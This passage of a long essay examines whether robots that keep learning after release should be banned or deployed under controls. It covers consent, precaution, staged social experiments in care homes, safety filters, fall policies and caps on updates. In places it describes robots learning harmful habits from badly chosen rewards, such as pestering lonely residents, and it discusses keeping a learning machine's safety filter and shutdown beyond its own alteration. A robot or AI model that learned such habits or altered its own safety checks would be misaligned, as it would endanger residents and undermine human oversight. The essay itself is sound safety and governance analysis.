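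Suppose a care robot learned a quicker way of lifting patients that saves ten minutes per lift but drops one patient in every 1,000 lifts. Across a fleet, that saves about 167 hours of staff time for each fall, which nurses could spend preventing other injuries. The operator might accept that exchange and the patient might refuse it, and both would be rational. Thoma writes about how to program machines, but the same conflict arises over releasing them. It is one reason why a bystander may still have a complaint against a machine with good average results.

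In a home, it is possible up to a point to ask bystanders for their consent. *Fostering Robots* (2025) proposes notices for visitors, a way to record their objections, and open logs of complaints. But a notice describes the robot only as it is that day. A guest who accepts it in March has not accepted what it learns by June, and a toddler cannot consent at all. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) discusses the difficulty of informed consent with social robots and how such robots can influence and deceive people. In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe a "consent illusion" in which people seem to agree just by being there, because a humanoid collects data from anyone who speaks or moves near it.

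In public places, the realistic substitute for individual consent is permission from someone who can refuse on other people's behalf. *Into the Wild* (2025) describes an attempt to put a robot in a student support centre in January 2024. Shortly before it was due to start, new managers took over and cancelled it, and the researchers needed several more months and further consultation to win approval. The managers could stop the project, although the students who used the centre had no vote. On the roads, only lawmakers can refuse on the public's behalf, and Vallor and Bekey object in particular to companies imposing risks without public discussion or legislative oversight.

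Permission from a public body can replace individual consent if the people giving it know roughly what they are permitting. A parliament can sensibly approve a car that stays within a stated level of risk, but not whatever the car later learns to do. The lack of consent is therefore a serious objection to open-ended learning, but a much weaker one to a machine whose possible harms someone has described and limited.

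### Would a frozen machine be good enough?

The case against letting machines learn in the field depends heavily on how well and how safely they would work without it. If a machine became useless or dangerous when its learning was frozen, a ban would be hard to defend.

Matthias argues that practically useful machines will have to learn during operation. His best example is a lift system in a conference tower, which would keep people waiting all week if it never adapted. Preventing a machine from learning can also cause injuries, because a robot that can't adapt to a worn knee will keep walking as if the knee were new.

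These examples are reasons to update a machine after release, but they do not show that it must change itself without anyone's approval. Gated updates can also correct for a worn joint or an unfamiliar type of kitchen, although the correction comes later. Some adjustments need no learning at all, such as the humanoid's adjustment to the weight of its load.

Learning in the field lets a machine improve sooner and adjust to places too unusual for the maker to bother with. If a home robot improved as much as the phone-packing fleet did, from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent success, and checking the new version took 30 days, a household that gave it 20 ordinary chores a day would see about 115 avoidable failures during the wait. That would be annoying, and someone who paid $20,000 for the robot might be furious, but most of the failures would be minor, such as towels left unfolded.

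The delay matters more when the old behaviour is dangerous. If a robot's knee is failing, 30 days is too long to wait. But a robot that detects the fault can slow down, stop or call a technician instead of experimenting with a new gait around the family. The exceptions are machines that cannot safely stop, such as a vehicle in fast traffic or a robot holding a patient. Even these need a safe way to finish what they are doing more than they need to learn a lasting new behaviour on the spot.

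Over several years, a machine that never changes is a poor substitute for one that learns, but a machine whose updates need approval is usually a good substitute. A lift adapting to a conference is an exception because the conference would be over before anyone had approved the change. Such a lift is also harmless enough to learn without approval.

### Precaution and the call to wait

Many critics appeal to precaution without saying what it requires. A usable precautionary principle has to specify what kind of harm it covers, how much evidence of that harm is enough, and what people must then do. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This allows people to act before they have proof, but does not require them to ban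 anything.

A version for learning machines might forbid anyone to let a machine learn among people if there is a known way its learning could cause death or grave injury, until its maker has shown that such harm is sufficiently unlikely. The maker would bear the burden of proof, but critics would first have to identify a specific mechanism, such as a reward for speed or the forgetting of an old skill.

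Rousi goes further and says that if a project involves many "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has yet thought of, it would be unwise to develop the technology, or at least to proceed before research and observation have identified them. No maker could meet that condition, because nobody can prove that no unforeseen dangers remain. Some may also appear only when people use the machine.

A more popular demand has the same difficulty. In June 2026, after somebody filmed a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest, *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) called for keeping robots away from people until they are "100% safe". The alarm is understandable, but no staircase or family dog is that safe, and read literally, the moratorium would never end. Dalcher asks whether a driverless car taking children to school should wait for ever at a junction until it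 can enter without risk. A more reasonable version would keep humanoids away from children until they pass a demanding test. It would also apply to frozen humanoids, because their kicks can hurt a child just as much.

The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that withholding a machine may also cause death or grave injury, so the principle seems to forbid both releasing it and not releasing it. This is a serious objection to keeping all driverless cars off the road, but it has little force against a ban on learning in the field, which still allows the cars on the road and only delays their updates. Precaution works best when there is an alternative that sacrifices little, and here there usually is one.

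The case for halting releases until standards exist is harder to judge, because current rules do have gaps. Floridi and Mökander (2025) say that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of concerns about AI systems that act in the physical world. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* reported that Britain had no clear framework for care robots in people's homes. The strict standards for industrial and hospital robots do not adequately fit homes with children, pets and untrained users. According to AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, even the updated international standard for personal-care robots predates modern AI capabilities.

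These critics want rules written, and the Loughborough report also predicts large benefits from care robots, such as less loneliness and some relief for overstretched carers. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry the laundry and coffee so that staff have time to talk to residents, but they add that this will remain fiction unless the robots are safe. If that picture is roughly right, a long halt would harm some of the people it is supposed to protect. It would also leave standards writers with little experience to draw on, unless it allowed supervised trials.

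A short halt on unsupervised home robots seems defensible only if it is limited to machines strong enough to seriously injure someone and ends with a specific event, such as the publication of an agreed test.

### Homes, care and public roads

Bans on using these machines in particular settings have more supporters than general bans, but the reasons given often have little to do with learning. Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons concerns blame. Lemaignan and colleagues discuss ethical "red lines" based on human dignity, which would exclude robots that degrade or devalue human life, for instance in warfare or the sex industry. For humanoids in general, they ask for safeguards around the learned controller, such as software that checks its actions while it runs. They argue that more training data reduces the risk of unsafe actions but can never rule them out.

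Humanoid Guide's *Ban call puts Chinese humanoid robots in U.S. policy fight* describes a July 2026 opinion essay by Autumn Dorsey and Josh Revoir, who want to keep Chinese humanoids out of American markets. They regard the robots as mobile data collectors and a threat to national security. Their ban would not address the dangers of self-learning, because it would exclude a Chinese robot that no longer learns and admit an American one that rewrites its own behaviour every night.

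The setting is only a rough guide to those dangers. Roads are full of people who cannot avoid the traffic, which is a reason not to experiment there, but human drivers also kill people, which is a reason to release a car that drives better. People in a home are often easier to hurt, and a robot there usually has no comparable toll to reduce, because people can do its chores themselves. For a frail person living alone, though, doing a chore without the robot may mean a fall with nobody to help. A ban on all learning machines in homes would ignore differences in what they learn, treating a robot that learns where the cups go the same as one that learns how fast to carry boiling water.

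The case therefore supports only a limited ban on learning in the field. The ban covers any behaviour that could seriously injure people who have not agreed to the risk and cannot easily avoid it, unless a limit the machine cannot alter keeps the possible harm small. The lift may go on learning where to wait, and a toy dog may try out new gaits because it is light and its motors are weak. The kitchen robot may learn where the family keeps things in its cupboards, but a person has to approve any change in how it moves near people or handles hot pans. A car may record every journey, but it may not try out new ways of overtaking in traffic.

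The case for the ban would be much weaker if engineers could show that a machine's limits hold whatever it learns, or if checking an update took so long that people died waiting for it. The ban would also need to cover memory as well as a network's weights, since an agent with fixed weights can still learn dangerous habits from its stored experience.

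## What is the case for releasing them under controls?

Critics of release want to know in advance what a learning machine will do in society. In 1980 David Collingridge explained why that knowledge tends to come too late, a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it has become very hard.

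Home robots could easily follow this pattern. A company with 200 robots in use could withdraw them all within weeks, but it would know little about what they learn around children. Ten years later it might know a great deal, but by then a million households might depend on the robots.

Most proposals for escaping the dilemma involve improving the early forecasts. Even so, forecasts can't predict everything, as van de Poel argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), and they can draw attention to dramatic but unlikely dangers, such as tiny self-copying robots that eat the planet. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and use the results to improve it. The idea owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred small social reforms, which people could learn from, to revolutionary ones.

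### Release as a social experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. Google's computerised glasses were experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is a mixed case, because engineers have run reactors for over fifty years but have hardly any experience of storing waste for 10,000 years. A learning robot could also be a mixed case if its body and motors are well tested but nobody has observed its way of learning in a home for long.

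Some effects of such a technology appear only after people start using it, so releasing it is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. Van de Poel wants people to run that experiment deliberately and under ethical rules. He started with three codes for research on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American regulations known as the Common Rule) and grouped their requirements under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted the requirements to technology, arriving at sixteen conditions.

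| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way left to learn about the risks and benefits. Someone monitors the effects while protecting privacy. The organisers can change or stop the experiment and are willing to. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable, scale up slowly, keep the arrangement flexible so that society does not get locked in, and avoid weakening its ability to cope with surprises. |
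| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect some benefit to society. It is clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment, including stopping it. |
| Respect for autonomy | The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body has approved it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or benefit particularly from it. Dangers and benefits fall fairly. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

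The medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can weigh unknown risks. Almost any robot company could meet that standard, so most of the protection has to come from the conditions about containing harm and stopping.

He also says that each condition holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and that experience may show that some need revising. The blog post *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) raises the question of whether any of the conditions are essential. For a learning machine, the best candidate is probably the ability to stop it, because there is little point in monitoring a robot that nobody can switch off.

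### Why not ask everyone for consent?

An engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger, first published in 1983, had already described engineering as a social experiment and proposed informed consent as the test. Van de Poel rejects this test because it is often impossible to identify everyone a technology might affect. Even if they could all be identified, each person would have a veto, however much everybody else stood to gain. One resident who refused to have a robot in a shared corridor would be deciding for the whole building, whereas a patient who refuses a new drug mostly decides for herself. People may also lack the information they need to consent, because a new technology may have effects that nobody has thought of, while doctors can usually tell a patient what a drug might do to her.

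Martin and Schinzinger suggested letting a group consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that requiring unanimity would bring back the veto problem, and he doubts that majority approval still counts as informed consent. He accepts it instead as another way to respect people's autonomy, and relies on the right to withdraw and the conditions about justice to stop the majority from exploiting the minority. This partly answers the complaint that bystanders never agreed to the risk, provided they really can withdraw.

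### Is it really an experiment?

In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system and controls it. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that anyone is in that position when a new technology enters society, because the system includes the laws and the people who operate it. For example, a manager who runs a trial in a care home is also part of the system being tested.

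Van de Poel largely accepts this. He says these experiments have no clearly distinguishable, scientifically trained experimenter, so he wants a clear division of responsibilities. He also expects people to learn by trial and error rather than by testing hypotheses.

Kroes also argues that the system under study must remain the same kind of system throughout an experiment, and that changing it ends the experiment or starts a new one. This point is harder to answer for learning machines, since a robot that changes its behaviour every night may be starting a new experiment each day and getting few results from any of them. Gated updates solve much of this problem because each approved version can have its own trial.

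The philosopher Martin Peterson has criticised the whole approach, most recently in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017). In *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel describes Peterson's objection: the approach replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether a particular experiment is. The new question may be just as contentious, but it is smaller. A council can decide whether two robots may work in one building until Christmas, and reconsider in January, without deciding whether learning robots are acceptable in general.

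### Acceptable misalignment

Van de Poel wrote about new technology in general, and Van Lier and colleagues apply his idea to robots capable of open-ended learning. They begin with alignment, the attempt to make a machine's goals and behaviour fit human values. They argue that perfect alignment is impossible. If a robot were perfectly aligned, nobody would need to predict what it would do, because whatever it did would be acceptable.

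One approach would be to build a robot that makes its own moral judgements. Nobody knows how to do that, and its judgements might differ from ours. The alternative is to give the robot a set of values, which someone has to choose without being able to consult everyone. A short list leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. People's values also change, and engineers may be unable to build all the exceptions and background assumptions into a machine.

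These difficulties matter more for some kinds of behaviour than for others. People may reasonably disagree about whether a care robot should keep reminding a resident to take pills she has refused, but almost everyone agrees that it should not knock her over. For physical injuries, the main obstacle is technical, and the evidence on forgetting and badly chosen rewards suggests that it is serious. Van Lier and colleagues also point out that a robot whose behaviour fits human values very closely may still learn one intolerable thing. Making alignment as close as possible is therefore not enough.

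Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so she limits the height they can fall from, softens the ground and removes sharp edges. She should also ask how often children will fall, which of them are most at risk and whether she could reasonably do more. The risk that remains after these precautions is called residual risk. They consider a robot's residual risk acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment.

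A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. This depends on how likely and how severe an accident is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible and whether small harms could add up. A robot that spills cold water every week may be tolerable, while one that might push somebody down the stairs once in ten years may not be.

Anyone justifying a risk must consider who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. It is not enough that customers or a majority accept a robot, because they may lack information or a realistic alternative. The judgement must also stay open to revision, because conditions can change. Playground equipment that was once safe, for example, has started to burn children as summers have become hotter.

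### Four stages of release

Van Lier and colleagues propose to release a robot in four stages. The first, system alignment, takes place before the robot has a job. Its developers make it robust enough to cope with unexpected obstacles and, where possible, with faults such as a broken sensor. They also match its appearance to its abilities. A robot should not have eyes that cannot see, and nobody should market it as a "friend". A robot's appearance can also hide what it can do. Boston Dynamics' Atlas looks human but can stand up in ways no human can, so a person beside it may misjudge where its limbs will go. The developers must also disclose what they don't know about the robot, and respond to those gaps with more tests, narrower conditions of use or a decision not to release it.

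In the context stage, a group including practitioners, regulators and ethicists considers a particular job in a particular place. They list what could go wrong and either accept the remaining risk, reject it or say what would have to change. They might alter the surroundings, for instance by restricting how people interact with the robot. Van Lier and colleagues advise against such changes where people do the job better, since they can create extra work and restrict staff for little benefit. In that case the robot should go back to its developers.

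The robot then begins to learn in public settings such as museums, schools and hospitals, which have identifiable groups of people, established rules and several levels of supervision. The organisation widens the robot's role step by step and phases out behaviour that turns out to be useless or harmful, or that helps some people at the expense of others. The result is an "authorized envelope", which limits what the robot may learn later.

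It may enter private homes only after this, and it may learn there only within the envelope. This safeguard works only if the envelope actually constrains the learning, which is an engineering problem. Van Lier and colleagues expect accidents at this stage to be rare and minor, with insurance to cover malfunctions.

### Living with animals

Van Lier and colleagues use animals to explain how people could live safely with a machine they cannot fully predict. Nobody knows exactly what a dog will do next, but its body, its past behaviour and its surroundings limit what it can do. They say animals "act unpredictably in a predictable manner". People put up a fence, keep the dog on a lead or warn the children, without expecting the dog to share their values.

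The comparison with animals also suggests rules for owners. Anyone may keep a hamster, but some exotic animals require a licence or training, and the authorities can remove a dangerous dog. Van Lier and colleagues want similar rules for robots, with penalties for owners who misuse them and a team that can disable and remove faulty ones.

The comparison is helpful, but people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and a new robot may have been on the market for six months. Unlike dogs, robots in a fleet share what they learn, and a software update can make them stronger. For robots to be predictable in the way dogs are, makers should keep each robot's strength, speed and range of actions fixed while it learns.

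### What does learning after release add?

These precautions are worth the trouble only if learning after release brings some benefit. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, consider learning on the spot an important basis for robots that work for long periods without help, especially in changing surroundings. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, explain that designers cannot anticipate every situation a service robot will meet, but a robot that runs for weeks can learn about those situations, become more reliable and so run for longer.

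Their own robots did run for longer. One of them, Henry, worked at a large care facility for elderly people in Vienna, where its jobs included guiding visitors and helping with walking therapy. Its longest run without a fatal failure or a visit from an expert was about seven days in the 2014 trial and about fifteen in 2015. The share of its permitted working time that it spent on tasks rose from 39 to 54 per cent.

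Learning was probably not the main cause of the improvement. Hawes and colleagues say most of the 2014 failures came from fragile software, which they fixed before the next trial. The improvement is therefore better evidence that engineers can repair a robot between trials than that a robot can improve itself.

Records from the 2015 robot trials in Vienna and at a British office show where learning might help. The robots had a fixed list of remedies for getting stuck. When they could find no path, 993 of 1,700 attempts to recover failed. When they got stuck on carpet, they ran their motors faster, and this failed 247 times out of 263. Learning to avoid the carpet would have prevented some of these failures, but so would marking it as out of bounds, which the system allowed engineers to do.

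A robot might also learn how to deal with people. *Learning on the Job* (2022) describes plans for a museum robot that learns from visitors how to hold their interest. In a care home, a robot rewarded for holding people's attention might learn to pester the loneliest resident. The best evidence of a benefit still comes from outside care work, from the fleets whose success rates clearly rose as they learned shop and packing work.

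Some benefits of care robots don't seem to depend on learning. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, gave a robot cat and a robot dog to each of four care homes in Cornwall and compared these homes with four that had none. After four months, symptoms such as anxiety and depression had fallen in the homes with robot pets and risen slightly in the others. The trial was small, 20 of the 83 residents taking part died before it ended, and the staff who scored the symptoms knew whether their home had the pets. Still, anyone who proposes a learning robot for a care home should say what learning would add to these benefits.

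### A trial in a care home

Suppose a company wants to put two learning robots into a home for 60 elderly people, many of whom have dementia. The robots would carry laundry and drinks and walk with residents to the dining room. They would learn which routes to take, how fast to move and how closely to approach each person.

Van de Poel's account and that of van Lier and colleagues both imply that the company should first learn all it reasonably can elsewhere. It could build a copy of the corridor and test the robots there while staff walk with frames and stop without warning. A group including nurses, a physiotherapist, relatives and residents would then consider each job separately. They might accept laundry and cold drinks, refuse hot drinks, and allow walks to the dining room only after further tests.

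A care home doesn't fit neatly into the four stages, because it is both an organisation with staff and rules and the residents' home. The robots should therefore start in the laundry and the staff corridors. After some months without serious problems, they could move into one shared lounge with a member of staff present, and only much later into the bedrooms of residents who want them there. An earlier study in a home for people with severe dementia, *Distributed agency in HRI*, used even stricter controls. A person controlled the robot remotely, staff and researchers stayed nearby, and only the residents could initiate close contact.

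On van de Poel's account, a democratically legitimate body, perhaps the local council, would approve the trial as a whole, and the residents would have a say in how it runs. Residents who are able to decide would also choose whether a robot may approach or record them. A relative or guardian would usually decide for the others. In the Cornwall trial, 30 residents consented to data collection themselves and authorised third parties consented for 53. But 253 residents had access to the pets, so most were not covered by either form of consent. That may be harmless with a toy cat, but a moving robot would share the corridors with everybody in the building.

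A guardian's consent in January is weak evidence of how a resident feels in April. Dementia researchers partly solve this by seeking assent, which means looking for signs that the person herself is willing. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, a Swedish study of how carers help people to move, treated signs of displeasure or increased agitation as reasons to leave a person out. *Mechanisms of impact and contextual aspects of a dementia special care unit*, a German study, checked for assent again at every observation session. Staff could do the same each time a robot approaches, and send it away if a resident seems upset.

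Neither van de Poel nor van Lier and colleagues say exactly what should stop such a trial. The home should decide this before the robots arrive, while nobody has a reason to explain away an accident. It could stop all the robots' learning after an injury that needs treatment, behaviour outside the agreed limits or a change the company cannot reverse. The nurse on duty should be able to switch the robots off without asking the company, and the trial should end on a fixed date unless the group votes to renew it.

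### Can the residents refuse?

A right to withdraw from a study is worth little if a participant has to give up her home to use it. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, examines experimental houses whose tenants live with new technologies while researchers study them. If a woman withdraws from a study in her own house, the researchers remove their device and her life goes on as before. If she lives in the researchers' house, she has to move out at her own expense and may lose touch with her neighbours. Mollen argues that these consequences amount to a penalty for withdrawing.

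A resident of the care home could be in either position. If the robots can leave her corridor when she objects, she can withdraw easily. If the home has reorganised its work around them, she may have to accept them or move out, and a frail woman of 87 might be unable to move. Her neighbours may also want the robots to stay. Mollen raises the same problem for couples and families in experimental houses, where one person wants to leave the study and the others don't.

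Van de Poel's conditions cover vulnerable people, but he does not explain how someone who shares a building with the robots can withdraw. Mollen suggests removing the disadvantages of withdrawing or studying only temporary residents. In a care home, this could mean keeping one wing free of robots and guaranteeing that anyone who moves there gets the same care. If the home cannot offer that, it should keep the robots out of the areas residents have to use.

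### Who judges the trial?

The company has an interest in a good result. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, points out that university scientists usually need approval from an outside committee that can stop their research, while companies that test technology in public largely regulate themselves. A partnership between a company and a university can use this difference to avoid outside review. When Facebook altered people's news feeds to test whether emotions spread between users, a review board at Cornell University decided that the university's researchers needed no approval because Facebook had already collected the data. A robot company could run the trial itself and give a university the records afterwards.

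Outside review may not be available even when researchers ask for it. For *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, a study in three Danish nursing homes, the researchers contacted the regional ethics committee, which told them they didn't need its approval, partly because the robot was not a medical device.

Van Lier and colleagues propose that a group of experts set standards and check that developers meet them. But the group would work from the developers' own documents, so it may miss problems they leave out. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled who should oversee the stages or which laws should enforce them. Mollen wants companies to follow the same ethical rules as universities. There is little evidence that such rules make research safer, as Mollen concedes, but an outside committee would at least not profit from selling the robots.

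### Injuries too rare for a small trial

A well-run trial can still miss a serious danger. Suppose that the two robots each make 50 trips a day for six months, or about 18,000 trips together, and that they seriously injure someone once in 100,000 trips on average. The trial has only about a one in six chance of revealing the problem. If the company then sells 2,000 robots, they will seriously injure about one person every day.

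Van de Poel proposes scaling up slowly. With 20 robots over the next six months, the chance of at least one such injury rises to about 84 per cent, and the company could stop long before it had sold 2,000. This is much better than going straight to mass sales, although the company would discover the danger because somebody got hurt. The calculation also assumes that the risk per trip stays the same. If the robots keep learning, the first 18,000 trips may be a poor guide to the next 18,000.

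Van Lier and colleagues accept that their experts will miss some possible accidents, which is one reason they want the judgement to stay open to change. Revising the judgement later is a reasonable answer for injuries that are minor or reversible. For more serious injuries, the robots need physical limits that don't depend on anyone having foreseen the accident.

### Stopping after the robots have sold

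Collingridge's dilemma returns if the trial succeeds. It is easy to stop two robots in one home, but not thousands in homes that have come to rely on them. Van de Poel's conditions call for avoiding this kind of lock-in, but a company that wants to grow has a strong incentive to make its robots hard to do without. Philosophical Disquisitions doubts that society will adopt van de Poel's approach for most digital technology, where the market has largely decided what is acceptable. It sees self-driving cars as an exception, possibly because their dangers are so obvious. Van Lier and colleagues leave open how commercial projects could use their framework. Their team for removing dangerous robots is meant for individual cases, not a whole fleet with the same harmful behavior.

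A care home that has dismissed its night staff cannot switch off its robots at night, even if its contract allows it to. A home can partly protect itself against this by keeping enough staff to manage without the robots, and by switching the robots off for a day now and then to check that the staff can still cope. This would use up some of the money the robots were supposed to save.

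## Can engineers keep a machine's learning within safe limits?

A care home can switch off a robot that has learned a dangerous habit, but it would be better if the robot could not learn one. Van Lier and colleagues want a robot's later learning to stay inside an "authorized envelope". Engineers can limit what the robot does, so that a bad habit causes less harm, and how it changes, so that the habit never forms. Their methods for limiting actions are much more mature than those for limiting changes.

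### A speed limit that depends on distance

The best-known method is the control barrier function. Engineers choose a quantity, h, that measures how much safety margin the robot has left. The robot is safe while h is above zero, and at zero it has reached the limit. To keep h from falling below zero, they restrict how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it must not shrink at all.

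Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, so h is the distance between them minus 0.5 m. If the robot drives straight towards someone who is standing still, h falls at the robot's speed, and the rule limits that speed to αh. With α set at 2 per second, the robot's top speed in metres per second is twice the remaining margin in metres. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, her speed counts towards the limit, so the robot's top speed is 1 m/s lower.

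| Distance | Top speed if the person stands still | Top speed if she approaches at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 0 |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s | must back away at 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | must back away at 1 m/s |

A robot that starts 1.5 m from a motionless person and always drives at its top speed will be 0.64 m away after one second and 0.52 m away after two, without ever reaching the limit.

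A program called a safety filter, placed between the learned policy and the motors, can enforce the rule. It passes on any movement that obeys the rule and makes the smallest possible correction to any that doesn't. If the policy commands a forward speed of 1.5 m/s towards a motionless person 0.75 m away and a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The filter needs no information about what the policy has learned, or why, so it is especially useful for a machine that learns in the field, provided that the learning cannot alter the filter.

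The figures for a motionless person also assume that the sensors are right and the robot responds instantly. If the sensors overestimate the distance by 0.2 m, the robot will stop 0.3 m from the person instead of 0.5 m. If it is moving at 2 m/s and takes 0.2 seconds to react, it will be 1.1 m away when it starts to slow down, where the limit is 1.2 m/s. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robots that improve themselves, stress that such guarantees depend on these assumptions. Computers also act in steps, not continuously. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, proved that the rule still holds approximately, with an error that becomes negligible as the steps get shorter. The robot in the example may use up about 2 per cent of its remaining margin in each step of a hundredth of a second.

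The robot must also be able to obey the rule. If a person walks towards a robot with its back to a wall, no movement satisfies it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method for cases where limits conflict, such as when a humanoid reaches around inside a cabinet. The method relaxes the limits and violates them as little as possible, which is sensible but no longer guarantees that the robot stays within them. Another method predicts where a person's hand will move and widens the margin when the prediction is uncertain.

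Engineers can allow for most of these problems with larger margins and slower robots, but not for a danger that h doesn't measure. The kitchen robot that scalded a guest braked in time to avoid her, so it could have obeyed a rule about distance perfectly. Protecting her required a limit on how suddenly the robot could stop while carrying a full pan, and to write that limit, somebody would have had to foresee that hot water could spill.

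### When caution is only a habit

A filter that runs all the time needs a good estimate of where everything is, which a humanoid with noisy sensors may not have. Yang and colleagues therefore used a filter only while training a robot in simulation. The filter corrected the robot's unsafe movements, and the robot lost reward each time, to teach it movements that needed no correction.

Researchers first tried this on a simple simulated agent that had to cross a space full of obstacles. They tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

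| Safety measures in training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Training with both measures taught the agent some caution, but removing the filter still raised its failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent with no safety training, probably because it had come to depend on the filter's corrections.

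Yang and colleagues then trained a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, in simulation. Without a filter, it steered around obstacles even when its commands would have made it hit them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high that a version trained without the barrier could not climb.

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, October 2026) applied the method to a G1 that carries heavy loads. Its h measures balance by comparing the spot where the robot would have to put its weight to stop itself falling with the area its feet can support. In simulated push tests, training with the barrier reduced the average worst departure from that area by 35.7 per cent. The strongest push the robot could survive from every direction tested rose from 110 to 130 newtons, but the robot still left the supported area while recovering. Dang and colleagues state that the finished policy runs without a filter, so the barrier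 "provides no runtime safety guarantee".

Keeping a safety filter outside the policy matters more if the robot keeps learning, because the filter stays the same as the policy changes. If the policy itself has learned to be cautious, later training could erase that behavior through catastrophic forgetting.

The Neural Simplex Architecture, described by Luo and colleagues, seems better suited to such a robot. When the learned controller issues a potentially dangerous command, a simpler, trusted controller takes over. The system retrains the learned controller during operation and later returns control to it. Its developers have tried it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. It would be harder to use on a humanoid, because the trusted controller would have to keep the robot upright from whatever position the robot was in when it took over.

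### When the robot falls anyway

People usually make an industrial arm safe by cutting its power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that a humanoid without power may fall over, which can be more dangerous than the original reason for stopping it. An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to be a controlled movement, such as sitting down.

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a G1 robot a separate policy for falling. A small network checks the robot's tilt and joints 50 times a second. When it predicts an unavoidable fall, the protective policy takes over and, for example, lowers the hips or braces with the arms. To train the system, the researchers simulated 81,920 runs in which slips, trips, pushes, sensor errors and other problems disturbed a walking robot.

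They then tested it in more than 5,000 simulated falls. Peak contact forces were 68.3 per cent lower than when the walking policy kept running, and peak joint torques 78.4 per cent lower. The rate of impacts on protected parts, such as the head and hands, fell from 99 to 0.7 per cent. On the real robot, the peak impulse was 22.1 per cent lower than in a mode where the joints only resist movement.

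The network gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning before a fall and mistook a stable moment for a fall 0.06 per cent of the time. At 50 checks a second, that would mean about 108 errors an hour. The number in ordinary walking is probably much lower, because the researchers deliberately disturbed the simulated robots. The network raised no false alarms when they pushed the real robot in controlled tests.

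All of this protects the robot. Training penalizes a blow to its head 2,000 times as heavily as a blow to its torso, but doesn't penalize hitting a bystander. A robot that throws out its arms to protect its cameras could injure a child. The system is also reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, and not on stairs, where a falling robot may be most dangerous to people below.

Meng and colleagues also tried the system with a different walking controller. The protective policy still halved the peak contact force, but the fall detector needed retraining because the robot now moved differently. A robot that taught itself a new walk could therefore make its own fall detector unreliable.

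### A new gripper

Engineers need to control how a robot changes. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that a skill may still work in a new setting where the evidence of its safety no longer applies. Anyone releasing an update needs evidence that all the parts are safe together, including the policy, the sensors' software, the monitor and the backup controller.

Nguyen and colleagues sort controls on updates into five layers: a cap on the size of each change, a test in simulation, a check that the robot has kept its safety skills, a check against human intent, and a way for humans to pause or reverse the process. They use a humanoid with a replacement gripper to show how the cap should work, and the same example can show what the other layers would have to do.

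Suppose a technician gives the kitchen robot a stronger gripper. The robot cracks a few cups, collects data on the failures and proposes an update to how it grasps.

The cap comes first because it takes little effort to apply. The robot's world model learned from the old gripper, so its predictions about grasping are now very uncertain. The cap therefore allows only a small correction, and the system checks the result after a few attempts. As the robot gains experience with the new gripper and its uncertainty falls, the cap allows larger changes. Keeping early corrections small should make mistakes easier to notice and reverse.

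This works only if the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate. A robot that is confident but wrong about its new gripper would be allowed to make a large change when that is most dangerous. Small changes can also add up. A robot that carries pans 1.7 per cent faster each night will double its speed in six weeks without making a large change. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the last one a person approved, as well as with yesterday's.

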